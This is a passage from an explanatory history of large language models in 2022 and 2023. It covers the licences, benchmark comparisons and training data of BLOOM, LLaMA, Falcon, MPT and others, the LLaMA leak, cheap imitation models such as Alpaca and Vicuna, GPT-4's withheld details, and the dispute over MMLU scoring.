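BLOOM's licence forbids some uses, so the model is not "open source" by the usual definition, although people often called it that. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the definition since 1998, does not accept licences that exclude any field of use, such as medicine or policing, even for good reasons. This is partly because software becomes hard to combine and reuse if every component has its own list of forbidden purposes. Le Scao and colleagues called their model "open-access" instead.

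Supporters of such licences answer that a language model is riskier than most software, and that developers who publish one should not have to give up all control over how people use it. The restrictions give the licensor grounds to sue, but it first has to find out about the violation, and people can run a downloaded model in private. A hospital with a legal department will obey the ban on medical advice, but a fraudster will probably ignore the licence, so it is likely to prevent more legitimate use than criminal use. It may, however, deter a company that would otherwise sell a harmful product openly.

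### YaLM-100B and GLM-130B

Yandex, which runs Russia's largest search engine, released YaLM-100B in June 2022. It had trained the model for 65 days on 800 A100s. About three-quarters of the training text was Russian, and the English part came from the Pile. The Apache 2.0 licence made it by far the largest language model that anyone could download and use for almost any purpose. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the start-up Zhipu.AI, followed in August, but researchers had to apply for the weights, much as they did for OPT-175B. It was trained on English and Chinese, and it learned by filling in blanks in a text as well as by continuing it. Its developers reported better scores than GPT-3 on several English tests, by about one point on MMLU and four on LAMBADA. *GLM-130B* (2022) covers 112 tasks and includes an appendix of lessons from the team's failures.

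By the end of August 2022, the main models on offer were these:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Who could get the weights | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone | Almost any |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone | Almost any |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved applicants | Non-commercial research |
| YaLM-100B | June 2022 | 100 billion | Anyone | Almost any |
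| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone | Any except those on a list |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | Approved applicants | Non-commercial research |

### Thirty models under the same conditions

Most of the scores so far come from the models' developers, who chose their own tests and prompts. Researchers at Stanford University set out to replace such results with a common standard in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022). They tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language. They measured seven categories of performance, including accuracy, fairness, bias, toxicity and speed, and covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and category.

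Every model got the same prompts, normally with five examples. The team ranked the models by how often each one beat the others in pairwise comparisons on each scenario. The most accurate was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API, followed by Megatron-Turing NLG and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. None of these three was available for download. The Stanford team found that such models were consistently more accurate than the open ones, although OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B had narrowed the gap considerably within a year. The gap was probably larger than HELM could measure, since Google and DeepMind had not made PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla available for testing.

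OPT-175B was the most accurate of the downloadable models and ranked slightly above the original GPT-3, which broadly supports Meta's claim to have matched GPT-3. GLM-130B ranked a little below GPT-3, and BLOOM was further down. YaLM-100B finished near the bottom, behind models a fraction of its size.

However, the ranking does not reflect a large difference in knowledge between the models. On the five MMLU subjects that HELM included, GPT-3 scored about 42%, OPT-175B 32% and BLOOM 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the other scenarios involve sorting film reviews, spotting toxic comments or finding an answer in a passage, which a model can do well without knowing many facts. OPT-175B could replace GPT-3 for a research group studying how language models behave, but not for a company that needed correct answers to factual questions.

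The training text is a more likely cause of this than size or the amount of training. The three models have almost the same number of parameters, so size can't explain it. Nor can the amount of training, since OPT and GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens each and BLOOM processed more. All three had about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what DeepMind recommended. OPT's text came from a smaller stock and included a great deal of casual conversation. Zhang and colleagues themselves suspected that PaLM's strong results came mainly from better and more varied text. BLOOM processed only about 110 billion tokens of English, well under half of GPT-3's amount, and YaLM-100B processed even fewer. HELM's core scenarios are all in English, so the scores didn't reflect the other languages these two models had learned.

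Instruction tuning mattered at least as much. Anthropic's model had less than a third of OPT-175B's parameters but beat it comfortably. BigScience also improved BLOOM's results by training it further on a large set of tasks written as instructions.

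## LLaMA, its leak, and GPT-4's undisclosed design (early 2023)

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) called the model a sibling of InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues had tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI had trained the new model for conversation, so it could answer follow-up questions and refuse inappropriate requests. Two months later ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, the fastest growth of any consumer application up to then, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023). Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and companies such as Snap and Quizlet built products on ChatGPT.

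Text models now had a mass market, so the details of how to build a good one became more valuable to competitors. In February 2023, Meta still published a full description of its new LLaMA models and gave the weights to approved researchers. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing even its size.

### Four models trained on public text

LLaMA is a family of four dense base models, which Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, described in nearly as much detail as OpenAI had given for GPT-3:

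| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² |
| 13.0 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² |
| 32.5 billion | 60 | 6,656 | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 65.2 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

The last two columns are calculated from the others, using C ≈ 6ND for the compute. Meta rounded the sizes and called the models 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B.

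The team used only text that other developers could also obtain. Web pages from Common Crawl made up 67% of the mixture and C4, Google's cleaned web collection, another 15%. Program code, Wikipedia and books contributed 4.5% each, and the rest was scientific papers and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. To filter Common Crawl, the team trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded pages that did not resemble the cited ones. The writers of the training text had not necessarily agreed to its use. Some of the books came from Books3, a part of the Pile, and authors including Sarah Silverman later sued Meta over its use of copyrighted books.

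The network combined improvements already used in GPT-3, PaLM and EleutherAI's models. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 A100 processors, each handling around 380 tokens per second. That works out to 149 teraFLOP/s per processor, or 48% of its peak speed.

### Why train a small model for so long

The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA was trained at close to DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but the two smallest models used four to seven times as many tokens per parameter. Touvron and colleagues accepted the extra training compute because a smaller model takes less compute to run, at about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

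Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when the extra training pays off. In their example, a developer wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. DeepMind's formula, with its exponents unrounded, gives roughly these figures:

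| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²² |
| Compute for 2 trillion tokens of use | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes more compute to train but less overall, and Sardana and colleagues put the saving at 17%. It makes up for the extra training compute after about 0.6 trillion tokens of use. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula, both models need much less training text, and the saving rises to about 28%.

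The developer has to guess demand for the model before training starts, and each additional token of training text helps less than the one before. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that the models kept learning throughout that range. They also found that a formula fitted only to ordinary training runs overstates how much extra text helps at such high ratios.

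Meta did not sell access to LLaMA, so the people who ran it got most of the savings. They also needed less memory, since the 13B model could run on a single V100, a data-centre processor from 2017, whereas OPT-175B needed 16.

### LLaMA against GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM

Touvron and colleagues compared their models with published scores for the others:

| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA 13B | Chinchilla | PaLM 540B | LLaMA 65B |
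|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | 46.9% | 67.5% | 69.3% | 63.4% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 78.9% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.0% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 81.1% | 77.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 60.5% | 78.1% | 83.7% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts, 64 examples) | 29.9% | 31.9% | 35.5% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
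| GSM8K (school mathematics) | – | 17.8% | – | 56.5% | 50.9% |

The 13B model beat GPT-3 on most tests, though often by only a point or two, with a thirteenth of the parameters and a quarter of the training compute. The corrected scaling formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for the 13B model and 2.01 for GPT-3, so the extra text alone probably doesn't explain the better scores. Better-filtered text and the newer network design are likely reasons.

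LLaMA-65B beat Chinchilla, which had used a similar amount of training compute, on nearly every common-sense test and was roughly level with PaLM, which had used more than four times as much. But on MMLU it scored 4 points below Chinchilla and 6 below PaLM. Touvron and colleagues suspected this was because their training data included only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the other models had trained on up to 2 terabytes of books.

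LLaMA had caught up with the best models described in papers, but not with the best that OpenAI was selling. Brief instruction tuning raised the 65B model's MMLU score to 68.9%, still well below the 77.4% that other researchers had already measured for code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 available through OpenAI's API.

### The leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out the terms of access on 24 February. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories would get the weights. Meta had used much the same procedure for OPT-175B, but far more people could run LLaMA, so outsiders had more reason to want the weights.

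Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted the model on the internet forum 4chan on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications. The post linked to a BitTorrent download, which lets people fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no single website can stop the distribution. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the incident the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

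Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness well. It also sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub, saying the copies were unauthorised and infringed its copyright. Both sites removed the pages named in the requests, but people kept sharing the files elsewhere. According to Fortune (2023), Meta said it would not give up open research.

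### Copies on laptops

On 10 March the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook. It used 4-bit quantisation, which rounds every parameter to one of 16 levels. The program stores the parameters in small groups, each with a scale factor that turns the levels back into approximate values. The 13B model takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but only 6.5 gigabytes plus the scale factors at half a byte. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) gives the actual file sizes as 4 gigabytes for the 7B model and just under 8 for the 13B.

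Willison, a software developer, had both running on a laptop by 11 March. A day later another developer ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that sells for about $55, and someone else soon ran it on a phone. The last two were only demonstrations, since the Raspberry Pi took about 10 seconds per token and the phone took 26. The model was usable on the laptop, although Touvron and colleagues had measured their scores without such drastic rounding.

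Willison had expected to wait years before a model of GPT-3's class could run on a personal computer. The post also listed likely harms, including spam, romance scams and automated radicalisation. Laptop models have improved a great deal since. In 2026 Willison reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on a laptop, could interpret the raw parameters of another machine-learning model.

### Two senators write to Meta

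In June 2023, the leaders of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how the company had assessed the risks. They put "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little it had done to prevent this.

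The senators granted that researchers can test a full model in ways that an API does not allow, and that closed development could leave the field to a few large companies. But they thought that developers could, for the time being, control centralised models better. They gave an example in which ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They asked, among other things:

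- how many researchers Meta had approved, and by what criteria
- what it had done to stop the weights from spreading
- whether it had considered an API or a restricted test environment instead
- whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' posts

The example with the note compares an instruction-tuned product with a base model that Meta had not trained to refuse requests. Meta could have added such training, though users could have undone it. The senators argued more convincingly that the leak was foreseeable, because a download offered to many independent researchers is hard to keep secret. Their evidence of harm was thin. The main misuse of LLaMA they could cite was people using it to write Tinder profiles and messages, and they acknowledged that the full extent of possible abuse was not yet known.

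Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Experts quoted by VentureBeat considered the letter a threat to open-source AI. Meta did not tighten its terms afterwards, and in July it released Llama 2 under a licence that also allowed commercial use.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA was a base model and often failed to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had solved this problem for GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University addressed it much more cheaply by having an OpenAI model write the training examples.

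For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model on OpenAI's API, and had it generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7B LLaMA on the generated examples, which took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

The total of under $600 leaves out the expensive part, which was developing the OpenAI and Meta models that Stanford used. Training the 7B LLaMA took Meta 82,432 processor-hours, more than 3,000 times Stanford's 24. At Stanford's price per hour, that would have cost up to about $340,000.

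Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. With so few comparisons, either model could really have been ahead by several percentage points. The test consisted mostly of everyday requests, such as writing emails, for which fluent text may be enough. Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

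Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence required it, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and the safety measures were inadequate for general use. They published the recipe and the data, arguing that once others knew the recipe, the data added little risk. They soon closed the public demo, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. By then others were building on the work. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) describes a spin-off, Alpaca-LoRA, which also ran on a Raspberry Pi.

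Vicuna, by researchers from five universities, followed on 30 March. The team fine-tuned the 13B LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in its title, with the asterisk pointing to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

The team had asked GPT-4 to compare the chatbots' answers to 80 questions, two chatbots at a time, and mark each answer out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. This doesn't mean Vicuna had 92% of ChatGPT's ability, since even the untuned LLaMA averaged 6.4 out of 10 and the marks depended on the opponent. Vicuna averaged 8.0 next to ChatGPT but 8.7 next to LLaMA. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer better than Vicuna's on 55% of the questions.

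### What imitation could copy

Claims like these encouraged the belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT, a research dataset and public chat servers, and fine-tuned three base models on them: the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B LLaMA. They varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

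At first the results looked as good as Vicuna's. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better. Standard tests of knowledge and programming told a different story. More imitation data brought no improvement on any of the tests and sometimes lowered the scores, while a larger base model raised them steadily. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the percentages of correct answers without examples in the prompt were:

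| Model | Base model | After imitating general conversations | After imitating answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The imitators had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. Asked to compare two machine learning methods, an imitator produced a tidy list of differences that was entirely wrong. A crowd worker without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss the errors. The imitators also learned some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

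Part of the drop on Natural Questions may come from how the answers are worded, because the test requires an exact match and tuning on conversations changes a model's phrasing. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict of this kind. They also noted that ChatGPT might have seen the test questions in training, and that they had tried only the simplest form of imitation, training directly on ChatGPT's answers.

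The last column of the table shows that imitation could work for a narrow task. Training the 13B model on 6,000 generated questions and answers about Wikipedia-style facts closed more than half of its gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that to match ChatGPT broadly, an imitator would need either a better base model or an enormous and varied collection of ChatGPT's answers. So the leak of LLaMA mattered more than the cheap tuning that followed, because it gave everyone a base model that few could have trained themselves.

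### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day after Alpaca appeared. The model accepts images as well as text. The base version scored 86.4% on MMLU, 23 points more than LLaMA 65B under the same conditions and close to the level Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. On a simulated bar exam, the tuned version scored in the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%.

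OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer trained to predict the next token, using public and licensed data, and then tuned with human feedback. It gives no further details about the model's size and design, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding them.

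Even the section on scaling gives no absolute numbers. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of program code by fitting this equation to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the loss that remains however much compute C goes into training, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The prediction was very accurate. But OpenAI left out the values of a, b and c and charted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a competitor could learn that such forecasts work but not how much compute to buy.

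The competitive reason is easy to believe, because AI21, EleutherAI and Meta had all used details from the GPT-3 paper to build their own models. The safety reason is harder to judge. Knowing GPT-4's size could help other developers build an equivalent and release it with fewer precautions, though it would not help anyone misuse GPT-4 through the API. The strength of the safety argument therefore depends on how long secrecy would delay those developers. The report doesn't show which reason mattered more to OpenAI. OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside experts, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

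OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-4's behaviour than about its design, and published a long account of the risks it had found and the measures it had taken. Blumenthal and Hawley compared this documentation favourably with Meta's, and a regulator worried about fraud would find it more useful. But Touvron and colleagues had published nearly everything another laboratory needed to rebuild LLaMA, so a scientist trying to explain why one model beats another would prefer their paper.

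In May 2023, Google also withheld the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the training compute for PaLM 2. The abstract of the model's technical report, reproduced in *PaperGuide* (2026), calls it better at reasoning and "more compute-efficient" than PaLM, but outsiders could not check the efficiency claim without those figures. Google warned that its products might not perform as well as the reported results, because they could use different versions of the model.

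Other companies launched models in 2023 without offering the weights for download. In March, Anthropic opened an invitation-only API for its chatbot Claude and a cheaper version, Claude Instant. The note-taking service Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo were already using Claude, according to Stanford HAI. AI21 replaced Jurassic-1 with Jurassic-2 the same month, and Cohere sold access to Command, a model tuned to follow business users' instructions. In June, the start-up Inflection AI introduced Inflection-1, the model behind its chatbot Pi.

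## Open models licensed for commercial use: MPT, Falcon and Llama 2 (2023)

In spring 2023 LLaMA was the best language model anyone could obtain, but a business could not lawfully use it. Meta's licence allowed only non-commercial research, and people who had the weights from the leak had no licence at all. The restriction also applied to models made from LLaMA, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, which were further limited by OpenAI's ban on using its outputs for competing models.

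Companies were free to build on older models such as GPT-NeoX-20B, but that model scored 26% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. A company that wanted its own chatbot therefore needed both a better base model with a commercial licence and fine-tuning examples that had not come from OpenAI.

### Remaking LLaMA

In March 2023, the chipmaker Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT, a family of models with up to 13 billion parameters. It trained them on the Pile at DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so even the largest was trained on about a quarter as much text as Meta's 13B LLaMA. EleutherAI's Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, were mainly for research on how models change during training. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, trained its StableLM models on 800 billion tokens.

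Other groups copied LLaMA directly. Meta had described LLaMA's training text but not published it, so the start-up Together led an effort, called RedPajama, to rebuild it from the description. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, then trained a model called OpenLLaMA on the rebuilt text. By early May they had trained it on 300 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for Meta's smallest model.

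MosaicML, a company that sold model training as a service, got to a trillion tokens first. It released MPT-7B on 5 May 2023, and Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, written before the software company Databricks bought MosaicML, gives an unusually clear account of the cost. Training took 9.5 days on 440 of Nvidia's A100 processors, which MosaicML rented out at $2 an hour:

440 × 9.5 × 24 × $2 ≈ $200,000

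This price covers only the final run, not the two years of work on the training software or the salaries of the people who prepared the text. Four machines failed during the run, and the software replaced them and resumed training automatically, whereas Meta's engineers had often restarted OPT-175B by hand. MosaicML also saved effort by taking part of its training text from RedPajama and its tokenizer from GPT-NeoX-20B.

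MosaicML tested MPT-7B and the 7B LLaMA on 12 tasks without giving them examples, and each model got the top score on six. But on MMLU, which tests knowledge, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 26.8% for MPT-7B and 35.1% for the LLaMA model.

The licences depended heavily on the tuning data. Companies could use the base model, released under Apache 2.0, and MPT-7B-Instruct, which MosaicML had tuned on examples from Databricks and Anthropic. Willison (2023), in *5th May 2023*, pointed out that MPT-7B-Chat was limited to non-commercial use because its training data came from OpenAI's models. A fourth version, tuned on fiction, could take in 65,000 tokens at once, while most downloadable models were limited to 2,000 to 4,000. MosaicML gave it the whole of *The Great Gatsby* and had it write an epilogue.

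MPT-30B followed in June, also under Apache 2.0. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 4.5 times as much computation as training MPT-7B did, and would cost roughly $900,000 at the same price and speed. MPT-30B scored 46.9% on MMLU, level with the 13B LLaMA, though it wrote code better than the 33B LLaMA.

### How Falcon's developers cleaned the web

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a publicly funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, started work on the Falcon models in August 2022. DeepMind's scaling results implied that a model of GPT-3's size needed about ten times as much text as the largest public English collections held. Most developers believed that a good model also needed hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers, which are limited in supply and take a lot of work to prepare. TII and the French company LightOn bet that web pages alone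 would be enough if thoroughly cleaned.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe the process, which starts from the raw pages in Common Crawl:

1. A blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address remove fraudulent and adult sites. The team also blocked Wikipedia and other popular sources of curated text, so that users could add them separately without duplication.
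2. A program extracts the main text of each page and leaves out menus, advertisements and footers.
3. A classifier identifies the language. Pages that are not in English, or that don't clearly belong to any language, drop out. At this point 48% of the pages remain.
4. Simple rules, mostly those DeepMind had used for Gopher, remove pages that repeat themselves or consist of keyword lists and other spam.
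5. A line filter deletes leftovers such as "3 likes" and navigation buttons. If these make up more than 5% of a page, the whole page goes. About 23% of the original is left.
6. The software removes pages that are nearly the same as others.
7. It cuts out any passage of more than 50 tokens that also occurs elsewhere word for word.

The collection was too big to check for duplicates all at once, so the team processed it in 100 parts and kept a list of addresses to catch pages that reappeared in later parts. In the end, about 12% of the original remained, or some 5 trillion tokens. TII published 600 billion of them.

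Step 6 uses a method called MinHash. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so the software computes 9,000 short fingerprints of each page from its five-word sequences. If two pages have a share s of their sequences in common, each fingerprint matches with probability s. The software sorts the fingerprints into groups and treats two pages as duplicates if they agree on every fingerprint in at least one group. With 450 groups of 20, the probability of this is

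P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

which comes to 99.5% for pages that share 80% of their sequences, 30% for those that share 70%, and almost zero for those that share half. (Penedo and colleagues write that they used 20 groups of 450, but with that arrangement even pages that share 95% would practically never match, so they probably swapped the two numbers.) The Pile's developers had used only 10 fingerprints, and Penedo and colleagues found that such lenient settings missed duplicates and made models worse.

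### Web text against curated text

To test the result, Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same design on different collections and compared their average accuracy on six tests, mostly of common sense and school science:

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (curated) | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 (Google's web collection) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
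| RefinedWeb after step 3 | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb after step 5 | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, finished | 56.2% | 59.8% |

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that repeated runs of the same experiment typically differ by about 0.7 points. The lead over the Pile is therefore probably real, but the lead over C4 could be chance. Either way, C4 was far too small for TII's plans.

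The advantage held up in longer training. After 350 billion tokens, a model with about a billion parameters averaged 50.1% on another set of tests when trained on RefinedWeb and 47.1% when trained on the Pile. A model with 7.5 billion parameters trained on RefinedWeb scored 55.3%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's Curie (53.7%) and GPT-J (53.5%).

Almazrouei and colleagues also replaced between 1% and 100% of the web text with books, conversations or technical writing. None of these mixtures produced a significantly better model than web text alone, and replacing more than 50% of the web text with books or technical writing made the model worse.

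Removing duplicates improved every collection Penedo and colleagues tried it on, while the filtering rules helped some and harmed one. They classed 45% of the text in the Pile as duplicated, and removing it raised the score by 1.1 points. EleutherAI had found little benefit from deduplicating the Pile when it trained Pythia, and the conflict between the two results has not been resolved.

These experiments undermine the belief that a good general model needs hand-picked text, but the tests leave out much of what such text might help with, including programming and long documents. The finished Falcon models did slightly worse on MMLU than on other tests, and Almazrouei and colleagues suspected that training on technical sources would have improved their MMLU scores.

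### Falcon-40B

TII trained the Falcon models themselves on some curated text as well as web pages, hoping to make them more versatile. English web pages made up 76% of the training data and web pages in other European languages 8%. Books contributed 6%, conversations from sites such as Reddit 5%, program code 3% and technical writing 2%.

TII trained Falcon-40B on a trillion tokens with 384 A100s, rented from Amazon's cloud service. It chose the cheaper version of the processor, with 40 gigabytes of memory, and slower connections between machines than specialised clusters have. Training took 2,800 petaFLOP/s-days:

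2,800 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about three-quarters of GPT-3's training compute. The corrected version of DeepMind's scaling formula predicts almost the same loss for both models, and by that formula Falcon-40B used close to the least compute needed to match GPT-3. On MMLU, however, Falcon-40B scored between 55% and 57%, depending on who ran the test, against 43.9% for GPT-3. Cleaner training text is the most likely reason, since changes to the network did not improve accuracy in TII's own trials.

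Those changes were meant to make the model cheaper to run. In the attention step, a model compares the current token with all earlier ones. It stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. A standard model stores separate keys and values for every attention head, one of many units that make the comparison in parallel. Falcon-40B has 128 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by 16 heads. For a text of 2,048 tokens, this cuts the memory needed to store them from 4 gigabytes to 250 megabytes, so one machine can serve more users at once.

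### From royalties to Apache 2.0

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) first released Falcon under its own license, the *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0* (2023). Research and private use were free, but companies had to apply for permission to use the model commercially. They then owed TII 10% of any revenue attributable to Falcon above $1 million a year, unless TII set another rate. The same obligations applied to models derived from Falcon, including any trained on its outputs.

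TII dropped the royalties in the same month it introduced them. On 31 May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) announced that Falcon-40B was moving to Apache 2.0, in response to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". The royalty would have been hard to collect anyway, because TII would have relied on companies running the model on their own machines to report their revenue honestly. Businesses could now use a model clearly better than GPT-3 at answering exam questions for free.

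### One test, three scores

In the same announcement, TII said that Falcon-40B outperformed LLaMA, citing its first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. The leaderboard listed the 65B LLaMA at 48.8% on MMLU, below the 63.4% Meta had reported. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the ranking, and another researcher, Yao Fu, ran the test independently and found LLaMA ahead of Falcon, according to Analytics India Magazine.

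The questions were the same in each case. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to three programs that mark the answers differently:

- The original program, from the test's creators, looks only at which of the four letters the model finds most probable. Meta had used an adapted version of this.
- Stanford's HELM has the model write its answer. If the most likely next token is anything other than the correct letter, even an unrelated word, the answer counts as wrong.
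- EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, meaning the letter followed by the full text of the option.

The prompts also differed in small ways, such as whether they named the subject. Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
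| LLaMA 33B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The Harness ranked Falcon-40B first, while the other two programs ranked it below both large LLaMA models. The Harness also produced a narrower range of scores. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it depends on the option's wording as well as on the model's ability to identify the right answer. A strong model can lose points when the correct option is phrased oddly. A weak model that hasn't learned to answer with a letter may gain some, because the correct option often reads more naturally after the question.

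A bug may partly explain LLaMA's low score. A user on Hugging Face's forum reported that the Harness had been splitting text into tokens incorrectly for LLaMA models, and that this lowered their average score across the leaderboard's tests by around 5 points.

EleutherAI's volunteers changed the Harness to match the original method, and Hugging Face recalculated the leaderboard. LLaMA 65B, which had taken more than twice as much compute to train as Falcon-40B, now led it by 8 points. The RedPajama model and Falcon-7B scored barely above guessing. Nobody had acted in bad faith, but the lead over LLaMA that TII had advertised disappeared under the new scoring.

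Differences in prompting continued to make published scores hard to compare after the dispute. Almazrouei and colleagues showed that listing the answer options in the prompt raised Falcon-180B's score on one science test from 63.7% to 83.5% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 44.5% to 27.4%. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still criticized developers for reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. A gap of a few points between two companies' published scores from this period is therefore weak evidence that one model was better.

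### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and this time companies could use it. Touvron and colleagues trained four sizes on 2 trillion tokens each:

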